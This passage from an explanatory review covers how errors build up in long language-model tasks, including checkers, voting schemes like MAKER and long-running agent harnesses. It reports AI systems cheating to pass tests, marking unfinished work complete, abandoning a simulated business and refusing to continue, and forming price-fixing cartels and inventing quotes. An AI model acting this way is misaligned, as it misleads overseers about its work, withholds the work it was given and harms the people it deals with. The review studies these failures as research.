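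In the SAT result, the formula was already in the context and the model did more computation with it on the second attempt, so the result doesn't conflict with the rule that a closed loop can't gain information. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, by contrast, checking meant doing the whole sum again. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether drawing several fresh answers would have been a better use of the extra computation.

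### Training on mistakes and their corrections

A model could also learn to correct a mistake right after making it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* with computer-generated maths problems. In each one, the model must calculate a quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a school, that depends on several others. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

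They inserted such mistakes into the training solutions. Before each correct step, with a fixed probability, they added the start of a premature step and a marker meaning "go back". They trained other models from scratch on the same number of tokens without mistakes, so these models saw more problems.

The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, models trained on solutions without mistakes scored 78%, and models trained on solutions with a 50% chance of a mistake before each step scored 94%. The score was about the same, 95%, when the wrong steps were excluded from what the model learned to predict. Training on mistakes did not teach the models to make them. Models trained with a 20% chance of a mistake went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely next step, and the models learned from the mistakes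 in training how to continue after a wrong one.

Ye and colleagues compared this with detecting mistakes and trying again. They trained a small classifier to read a model's internal state and predict whether it was ready to compute a given quantity. When the classifier flagged a bad step, the software backed up and generated another. The model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. The classifier was 99% accurate on average across all quantities, but it caught only about 60% of the steps where the model had gone wrong.

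In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of added weights, couldn't teach correction to a model that had seen only perfect solutions. Tsui used the same kind of fine-tuning on 5,306 examples and reduced the blind spot by 76%. It probably worked there because Tsui's models had already read many arguments and corrections by people, and needed only a little training to use what they had learned. Ye and colleagues' problems had just one main type of mistake and very easy arithmetic, so the size of their gain may not carry over to ordinary text.

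### Asking for improvements ten times

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) studied 144 chains in which GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash revised its own answers for ten rounds. The tasks covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half the chains received one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a factual lookup.

In chains without a check, the average edit distance between successive versions fell 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. In chains with a check, it rose 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

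The Mirror Loop shows that revisions get smaller, which fits the paraphrasing experiments, but it is weak evidence that outside checks improve answers. A model that has reached the right answer should also stop changing it. DeVilling writes that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly without checks, but gives no figures. The larger revisions after a check could also be a reaction to any new text in the prompt, because no chains received an uninformative insertion of the same length. Serval's ledger experiment included a comparison of that kind, so it is much better evidence that correct outside information can repair a chain. The Mirror Loop is also a small, single-author study of three inexpensive models that are now old.

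### Why the checker's errors have to be different

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and a checker accepts all the right ones. How much it helps depends on how many of the wrong ones it misses. For 1,000 answers:

| | No checker | Checker misses 20% of errors | Checker misses 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 20 | 80 |
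| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 10% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Chance that ten accepted answers are all right | 35% | 80% | 43% |

The checker that misses 80% of errors still gives the correct verdict on 92% of answers, compared with 90% for a checker that accepts every answer. As with Ye and colleagues' classifier, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a checker catches errors.

Bayes' rule shows where the benefit comes from. When a checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right change by a simple factor:

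$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Before the check, the odds that the output is correct are 9 to 1. Approval from a checker that misses 20% of errors multiplies those odds by 5, to 45 to 1, while approval from one that misses 80% multiplies them by only 1.25. If a checker accepts all of the generator's mistakes, the factor is 1 and its approval is no evidence that the output is correct. A model could therefore be good at checking another model's work but poor at checking its own.

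*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured this across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Its "verifier gain" is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. For the two checkers above, the gain is 7.8 and 1.8 points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking related models' answers, and most from checking answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models.

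One reason for the small gain from self-checking may be that strong reasoning models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, but in only 1% to 2% of those from older models such as Llama 3.

Using a checker from a different developer doesn't guarantee different errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models' errors were correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, only 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same ones.

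*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on judgements of preference, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the human ratings used as the right answers, or may reflect conventions that the judges weren't told about. That would help explain why changing the judge seems to help more on maths problems, where answers are less open to dispute.

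In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, probably all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But that wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come more from using a stronger reviewer than from using a different one. A fresh session alone hardly helped the original model, and even the best pair of reviews missed more than 40% of the errors. The study is small, and its single author couldn't fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

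Hiding the original answer from the checker is another way to make its errors differ from the generator's. In *SelfCheck*, Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) had a model work out what a step was meant to achieve, redo the step without seeing the first version, and compare the results. They did this because models that check an answer directly tend to approve it whether or not it is right. To check the bridge summaries this way, one could ask a model for the next inspection date using only the engineer's report, then compare its answer with the summary.

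A second model can check when a particular bridge is due for inspection only if it has the report. Its weights differ from the first model's, so it has some different knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't include this bridge's inspection date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a critique doesn't become external evidence just because a separate call produced it. The critic needs an observation of its own, such as a test result.

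### Search with a program as the judge

When a program can do the judging, a model's mistakes cost much less. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in late 2023, searches for mathematical constructions by having a language model write programs that build them. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, extends the idea to larger programs. Both work much more like natural selection than a single chain does, because they keep a population:

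| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model varies | One function inside a program that people wrote | Marked sections of a larger program |
| What the evaluator scores | The result of running the program | The result of running the program, on one or more measures |
| What the software keeps | High-scoring programs, in several separate groups | A collection of high-scoring and varied programs |

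In each round, the software prompts the model with some of the programs it has saved and requests a better one. It runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise records its score. The model's weights never change, but good programs become examples in later prompts. Keeping separate groups or varied programs stops one early success from dominating those examples.

In one problem, FunSearch looked for the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It found a set of 512, when the best known had 496. The evaluator only had to check that the set obeyed the rule and count the points, so the model's confidence didn't matter, nor did the number of bad programs it had written. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires, and that algebra can also be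 checked exactly.

Large searches need an evaluator this good, but few tasks have one. Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's programs is a real improvement, and the evaluator wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the rest. A million attempts would produce about 10 real improvements and 100 false ones. Rejecting 99.99% of bad programs would be excellent for reviewing ordinary work, but here most of the programs the evaluator accepts are not real improvements.

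### Passing the check without doing the job

False acceptances needn't be random. If an output can pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure, selection favours it just as strongly as an honest solution. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt solves the task properly and $g$ the chance that it passes in some unintended way. Among the attempts that pass, the share that didn't really solve the task is

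$$\frac{g}{s+g}.$$

If $g$ is 1% and the model solves the task properly half the time ($s$ = 50%), about 2% of passing attempts are false. If the task is so hard that $s$ is only 0.1%, about 91% are false. A loophole that hardly matters on easy tasks can therefore account for nearly all the apparent successes on hard ones, even if the model is no more likely to use it there. Training on the attempts that pass makes this worse, because it also makes the model more likely to use the loophole.

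In METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate of the model's 50% time horizon varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counts cheating. The estimate is 11.3 hours if METR treats runs in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours if it treats them as successes.

Neither figure cleanly measures what the model can do. METR's tasks earlier in the year were at most 30 hours long, so the 270-hour horizon is a long extrapolation, and it also counts cheating as success. The lower figure may be too low, since the model might have completed some of those tasks if it hadn't cheated. But for someone who wants to hand over a long job, a run that cheats is a failure even if the model could have done the work honestly.

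A passing result alone can't distinguish these cases, so someone or something has to examine how the model got it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends that the step that fixes the work should not be able to change the verdict. Developers can also hide some tests from the agent and score its finished work on them. But if they keep rerunning the agent until it passes the hidden tests, they start selecting for whatever passes those tests too.

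## Can splitting, voting and discarding suspect answers remove errors from a million steps?

Programs can't check many of the steps in a long chain, but software can ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. This kind of voting can remove random slips, but it adds no outside information, so it can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to take a small model through more than a million dependent steps without an error.

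### One move per call

Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin tested their system, MAKER, on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 never succeeded beyond eight disks, or 255 moves, when they had to write out the whole solution in one answer.

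MAKER handles each move like this:

1. The software starts a fresh call with the current position of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. It includes nothing else from the history.
2. The model works out the move and writes down the position that results.
3. The software discards the answer if it is too long or badly formatted. Otherwise the answer counts as one vote.
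4. The software keeps requesting answers until one of them has $k$ more votes than any other. The winning position goes into the next call.

The rule is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

No call contains earlier answers, so past mistakes can't make new ones more likely through error self-conditioning. But MAKER never goes back to earlier steps. If a wrong position wins a vote, the next call starts from it, so the vote has to be right practically every time.

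### Why a lead of three is enough

Let $p$ be the probability that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every vote. The wrong answer now wins. Since the winner always finishes exactly $k$ votes ahead, the original sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as probable as its mirror image. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore $(p/(1-p))^k$ to 1, and over $s$ steps

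$$P(\text{all right}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

For the 20-disk puzzle and a model with 99.9% step accuracy, this gives:

| Required lead, $k$ | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 998,000 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 997 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |

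Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 999 times rarer, so it allows a chain roughly 1,000 times as long. This is why the lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a target success rate $t$ close to 1, it is about

$$k \approx \frac{\ln\bigl(s/(-\ln t)\bigr)}{\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)},$$

rounded up. A 95% chance of finishing the puzzle takes a lead of 3 at 99.9% step accuracy, 4 at 99%, 8 at 90% and 42 at 60%.

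A step needs about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, which is just over three for the accurate model and about 210 for the model with 60% accuracy. The total number of calls grows like $s \ln s$. The votes on one step can run at the same time, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to $s$.

Asking for many moves in each call can make voting far more expensive. At 99.9% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 22,000 gets 10,000 moves in a row right. The rest go wrong in different places and rarely match each other, so the software has to keep sampling until entirely correct answers repeat. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost per move grows like $1/p^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the accuracy per move and $m$ is the number of moves per call. For the same required lead, the cost per move is 2.7 times as high with 1,000 moves per call as with one, and about 22,000 times as high with 10,000.

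At 99.9% accuracy, then, ten moves per call would cost only about 1% more than one. The formula gives strong reason to avoid very long calls, but hardly any reason to insist on a single move. A better argument for keeping calls short is that accuracy tends to fall as a call gets longer, which the formula doesn't include.

### The 20-disk run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy on a random sample of moves. Error rates stayed about the same as they added disks, and some small models did about as well as more advanced reasoning models. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model but wrote out its working for each move. Even a reasoning model that never made a mistake would have cost more in total.

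They set $k$ to 3 and discarded answers longer than 750 tokens. They generated the first answer for each move at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1.

The system made every move correctly. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so later rounds added almost nothing to the cost. A simpler rule, accepting the first answer to get three votes, would also have produced a perfect solution.

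One flawless run is weak evidence for a predicted success rate of 99.9%, since a system that succeeds half the time would also produce one in half of its runs. The votes on individual moves are more informative and show that errors were not fully independent. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The correct move was disk 2, but many answers moved disk 13 onto the peg where disk 2 was on top. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model read the list of disks on that peg from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top one.

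MAKER was somewhat lucky here, because the wrong answers agreed on the move but wrote disk 13 at different ends of the new list. Votes count together only if both the move and the new position match exactly, so the votes for this mistake were split between two candidates. Both positions also had a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a few lines of code enforcing the puzzle's rules would have rejected them without any voting. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program could solve the whole puzzle, and use the puzzle only to test how far a model can go.

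An earlier check had found no sign of shared errors. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. But at about one error per 1,000 moves, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check could detect only a very strong correlation between the runs' errors.

The full run was a better test of whether errors were independent. If they were, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers, and higher still when it also repaired badly formatted ones.

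### Discarding, repairing or forcing the format

Long answers were a warning sign, because the error rate jumped from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten beyond about 700 tokens. At move 539,011, for example, the model treated a disk as movable even though another disk was on top of it. It found three legal moves when the rule should have left only one, and kept repeating the same arguments until it ran out of tokens.

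So few answers were this long that discarding them hardly changed average accuracy, and the required lead stayed at 3. But discarding them did reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. About nine in ten of the long answers were right, but replacing a discarded right answer requires only one more call, whereas two matching wrong answers can bring a wrong move close to winning.

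Badly formatted answers raise the same issue. Developers can discard them, repair them or prevent them with *grammar-constrained decoding*, in which software stops the model from writing any token that would break the required format.

| Method | What it guarantees | What happens when a confused model breaks the format |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding | Every answer that counts passed the format check | The answer is lost, and the software requests another |
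| Repairing | Software can read the repaired answer, if the repair works | The answer gets a vote |
| Grammar-constrained decoding | Every completed answer has the right format | The model can't break it, so the answer gets a vote |

None of these guarantees that the move is right. Repairing and constrained decoding save calls, but they also hide formatting errors, which can be a useful warning. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues found that a model that got the format wrong was more likely to have become confused earlier in its answer. Their repairing software would add a missing bracket, for example, and count the answer as a vote. They didn't test constrained decoding in MAKER, so its effect on shared errors there is unknown, but they note that it enforces structure reliably and often helps the software that uses the output.

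MAKER's stricter check also covered a little of the content, rejecting any position that didn't include each of the 20 disks exactly once. An ordinary grammar could force the model to write three lists of numbers, but it wouldn't stop the model from leaving out a disk.

If a share $v$ of answers passes the checks, discarding the rest multiplies the number of calls by $1/v$, so rejecting 5% adds about 5% more calls. A bigger danger is that a length limit could remove good answers on difficult steps, where a model may need to write more to get the right result. MAKER mostly avoided this because the puzzle's moves were all about equally difficult.

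### When a wrong answer gets the most votes

Voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often, even if it is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins only 23% of the time when voting stops at a lead of 3 votes. Requiring a lead of 10 lowers that to under 2%. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as no single wrong answer is more common.

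Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. If a model is 60% accurate on ten harder moves and 99.9% accurate on the rest of the million, its average is still almost 99.9%, and a random sample of 10,000 moves has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. But with a lead of 3 votes, those ten moves reduce the chance of a flawless run from 99.9% to about 7%. Getting all ten right with 95% probability would take a lead of 13, and because the software can't identify the harder moves in advance, it would have to collect at least 13 votes on every move.

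In MAKER, most of the model's errors didn't recur when the software called the model again, which suggests that *Cognitive Cells* (2026) is too pessimistic in calling copies of one unchanging model "a maximally correlated ensemble". But the description fits a move like 10,241 much better, since every call received the same misleading list. *Odds Law* (2026) concludes more generally that correlation limits how much voting can help.

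Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. For example, writing the disks in another order might have prevented the misreading at move 10,241. Using different models helps less when they make the same mistakes, as models from different developers often do.

### Why voting barely helped with running totals

Sinha and colleagues tried voting on their running-total task and found only a marginal improvement. At each turn, they drew many direct answers from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3, using as many tokens in total as the same model used when it reasoned step by step, and kept the most common answer. Voting did much worse than reasoning, and it didn't match a larger model that answered directly.

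If the errors had been independent, voting should have helped a lot. A model with 95% accuracy per turn has a 50% horizon of about 14 turns. A majority of five independent answers would be right 99.9% of the time and extend the horizon to about 600 turns. So either the answers shared their errors, or the right answer was often not the most common one.

Both are plausible, because the experiment differed from MAKER in important ways. Gemma3 had to answer without any working, whereas MAKER's gpt-4.1-mini wrote a few hundred tokens of reasoning before each vote. Voting can't correct a step that a model usually gets wrong, and none of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested without working could reliably complete even a single turn when each turn added two numbers instead of one.

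Another difference is that Gemma3's earlier answers stayed in the context, while MAKER's calls contained only the current position. A mistake in those answers could therefore bias all of Gemma3's votes on the next turn in the same direction. Sinha and colleagues found separately that Gemma3 lasted longer when they removed old turns, which supports this explanation.

Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this, which would test voting on the same task with and without written reasoning, and with and without earlier turns in the context. For now, the two results are compatible, because voting can make a very reliable step almost perfect but does little when the same cause of error affects every vote.

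### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea of removing errors by voting dates back at least to 1952, when the mathematician John von Neumann gave the lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He asked how a machine could work reliably if each of its components sometimes failed. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he suspected that such a machine was possible because animal brains perform long computations with noisy parts.

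His first design runs three copies of a circuit and passes their outputs to a component that returns the majority value. This component can also fail, with probability $\varepsilon$. If each copy is independently wrong with probability $\eta$, the result is wrong with probability

$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

With $\varepsilon = 8\%$, repeated voting settles at an error rate of just over 10%. If $\varepsilon$ is one-sixth or more, the error rate drifts to 50%, which makes the output worthless. A version that works for any circuit needs $\varepsilon$ below 0.73%, and it triples the number of components for each added layer of computation, so 160 layers multiply the number by about $10^{76}$.

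His second design, *multiplexing*, needs fewer components. It sends each signal along a bundle of lines, which means yes if at least 93% of them are on and no if at most 7% are. Each operation makes a few more lines disagree with the rest, so special components then take majority votes among the lines and push the bundle back towards all on or all off. This is an almost pure case of stabilising selection, with two standards, all on and all off, and a correction after every step.

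If components fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines gives an unclear or wrong signal in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines does so about once in several billion operations. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Adding 25% more lines would make errors 1,600 times rarer. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) explains that the redundancy has to grow with the logarithm of the circuit's size and works only if components fail rarely enough.

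MAKER follows the same logarithmic law but needs three votes where von Neumann's computer needed thousands of lines. A major reason is that MAKER counts votes with ordinary software, which almost never makes a mistake. In von Neumann's computer, the parts that corrected errors were as unreliable as the rest. A system in which one language model tallies the answers of others would face a problem closer to von Neumann's than to MAKER's.

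He also anticipated both of the main difficulties with language models. His calculations require errors to be spread randomly over a bundle, so he shuffled the lines between votes. Without shuffling, a circuit that feeds its output back into its input can preserve an error indefinitely. His example is a component that fires on every second tick. If it misses once, it stays out of step until another error corrects it, much as Qwen3-8B kept counting correctly from a wrong number in the ledger experiment. He called it "an unrealistic assumption" that every component has the same constant failure rate, since the rate probably depends on the input, the component and its history.

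### What a task has to provide

Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle used to test MAKER, has features that ordinary work seldom has. The prompt contained a complete strategy, and the puzzle was already divided into moves. Under that strategy, each position had exactly one correct next move, so right answers matched word for word. Each call had to pass only a list of 20 disks and the previous move to the next call.

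Summaries of the bridge report would fail almost all of these tests. Ten good summaries would be worded ten different ways, so none would match. Voting on one fact, such as the date of the next inspection, would remove random slips, but only while the report was in the context.

Meyerson and colleagues began to remove these conditions by letting models divide the problem themselves. One set of calls proposes ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and another votes on the proposals. The system repeats this up to a fixed depth, solves the small problems and votes again on how to combine the results. With gpt-4.1-mini, more votes raised accuracy to 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and to 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. This extends the approach to a problem whose steps nobody supplied, although multiplication still has a single right answer and a well-known method.

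For plans, designs or arguments, a model would have to judge which proposals are equivalent and which are better. The votes would then be subject to the preferences and blind spots that model judges share. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) says MAKER combines splitting and cross-checking as the paper's own theory recommends, but that theory's guarantees don't cover general debate between models, where a message can be persuasive but wrong. Cognizant describes MAKER as a way to execute a known plan, and names planning and generating ideas as the next step.

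## What keeps an agent coherent over days of real work?

MAKER was given a complete plan for its puzzle, and the disks moved only when it moved them. An agent that runs a business or writes software for days has to make its own plans while deliveries arrive late, tests fail and other agents edit the same files. The evidence on how well agents do this comes mostly from simulated businesses and developers' accounts of their own projects.

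### A simple job that fell apart

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent looked up wholesalers with a search engine and ordered stock by email. It instructed a sub-agent, which stood in for a human helper, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. Software simulated the suppliers' emails and the customers, who bought less when prices were high and more on some days of the week.

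A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but each call contained only the last 30,000 tokens of the history. For anything older, the agent had a notepad and two databases. Its score was its final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model did the job five times, and one person did it once:

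| | Average net worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

None of the tasks was hard, yet runs of the same model differed enormously. Sonnet averaged more than two and a half times the person's result, but sold nothing in one run. Five runs are enough to show this spread but too few for a reliable ranking.

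Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods came later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error when it tried to stock them. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem. Instead, one Sonnet agent declared the business closed, described the continuing $2 fee as a financial crime and emailed the FBI. Whenever the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business no longer existed. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and shortened the deadline for a refund from 30 days to one second.

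Part of the problem was that these agents were quite consistent with what they had already written. Once an agent had written that its business had failed, its later messages continued from that claim, much as Qwen3-8B went on counting from a wrong number. Agents rarely recovered. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine, so it tried again and made some sales.

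A full context window doesn't explain the breakdowns. On average, Sonnet's 30,000-token window filled on day 51, but its sales didn't stop until day 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its window would have filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

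Nine averages are weak evidence, though, and they bear only on whether a full window mattered. The window's contents could still have mattered, since a false belief about a delivery takes up little room. Backlund and Petersson didn't test this by editing the histories, the way Sinha and colleagues had for running totals.

### Newer agents in the same business

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a longer, harder version of the benchmark that runs for a full simulated year, with adversarial suppliers and delivery problems. In the first version, all the leading models used their tools much less after about 120 days. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the top models now use them consistently throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $7,204. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an average of $11,182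 for Claude Opus 5 in a test where three models ran competing machines. The rules differ, so these amounts aren't comparable with each other or with those from 2025, but the best models no longer seem to lose coherence when a delivery is late.

Staying on task isn't the same as behaving well. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, found in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 was less inclined to fix prices than its predecessors but also performed worse. The company's later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that invented a rival quote to get a better price from a supplier and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

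A final balance also gives little information about why a run went well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026) describes newer evaluations that add measures of progress or trace gains and losses to particular actions. Developers of real agents need similar detail to find the step that went wrong while there is still time to fix it.

### Files, fresh starts and summaries

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* addressed software projects too long for one context window. A summary with the same title lists three typical failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through. Agents in later sessions found some working code and declared the whole project finished. They also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

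Anthropic kept the state of the project in files. According to notes on the same post in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a first agent writes a start-up script, a progress log and a list of more than 200 features. It then makes the first *commit*, a saved version of the project that later sessions can return to. In each later session, an agent starts with an empty context and reads the log and the commit history. It then builds one feature, tests it in a browser and commits the result.

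The feature list makes it harder for the agent to call the program finished too early, and working on one feature at a time keeps a session from running out of context with half the program broken. The agent may change only the field that records whether a feature passes, so it can't make the job easier by rewriting the list. But it fills in that field itself, so the list is only as reliable as the browser test.

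A fresh context also removes old mistakes and dead ends. In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Summarising the conversation didn't fix this, but starting a new agent with an empty context and a handover file (a *reset*) did.

A reset works only if the file contains everything the next agent needs. If the file leaves out the reason for a design choice, the next agent may undo the choice. A summary has the same weakness, though the agent usually keeps its most recent messages too. besthub.dev's *From Harness Design to Managed Agents*, a digest of Anthropic's advice, warns that aggressive summarising can discard details that matter later. It describes clearing old tool results as the safest option. The harness deletes the output of each old tool call but keeps a record that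 the call was made. The agent can usually open a file again if it needs the contents, but it can't recover a decision that existed only in the deleted conversation.

Keeping clutter out of the context avoids some of these losses. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could write code to filter its tools' output. Filtering might help because irrelevant text can cause errors, as in Serval's ledger, where it made a model lose count.

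These measures can become unnecessary. When the engineer switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the model largely stopped wrapping up early, and the harness could go back to one long session with automatic summaries. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. A developer therefore has to keep testing which parts still help. The engineer first cut many parts at once, which made the results worse without showing which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.

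### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a two-week experiment from early 2026. Sixteen Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. They worked without internet access over nearly 2,000 sessions, and the computing cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust. It can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

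Each session started in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the working environment), where the agent read the progress files and chose a task. It claimed the task by adding a file to a shared folder, so no other agent would start on it. When it finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and the software started a new session.

Carlini put most of the work into the tests, since an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. The tests printed only a few lines, because long output would fill the agent's context. A quick mode ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

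This broke down when the agents reached the Linux kernel. The kernel was a single enormous test, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. The test software compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random few with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in those few files. If it failed, the software recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow the search. This let each agent work on a different bug in a different file.

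Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added *continuous integration*, software that runs the tests on every change, and stricter rules to stop commits from breaking existing code. These checks protect what already works, but they can't produce a change good enough to pass. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but wasn't fully successful.

One of them concerned an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, where the compiler generated over 60 kilobytes of code and the limit was 32. The compiler calls GCC for that stage instead. The programs it compiles also run more slowly than GCC's do with all optimisations switched off, even though one agent was assigned to make them faster. Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and, as Willison quotes him, judged it closer to "a competent textbook implementation" than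 to an experimental research compiler.

### Moving Bun to another language in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project with an even better standard. Sumner had started Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in the language Zig. Many of its crashes and memory leaks came from having to release memory by hand, which Rust largely automates. In May 2026, up to 64 agents at a time, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. At list prices, the tokens would have cost about $165,000.

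The existing test suite, with over a million individual checks on each operating system, served as the standard. Because the tests were in TypeScript, they could run on both the old program and the new one. Reviewers could also compare each new file with the old one, and the Rust compiler rejected many kinds of memory error.

Sumner didn't start with the whole program:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude on how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and the model wrote the results into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
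2. A trial on three files showed whether the guide and the reviewers worked.
3. Agents translated all 1,448 files, with two reviewers and a round of fixes for every change.
4. The Rust compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the software divided among the agents as a list of jobs.
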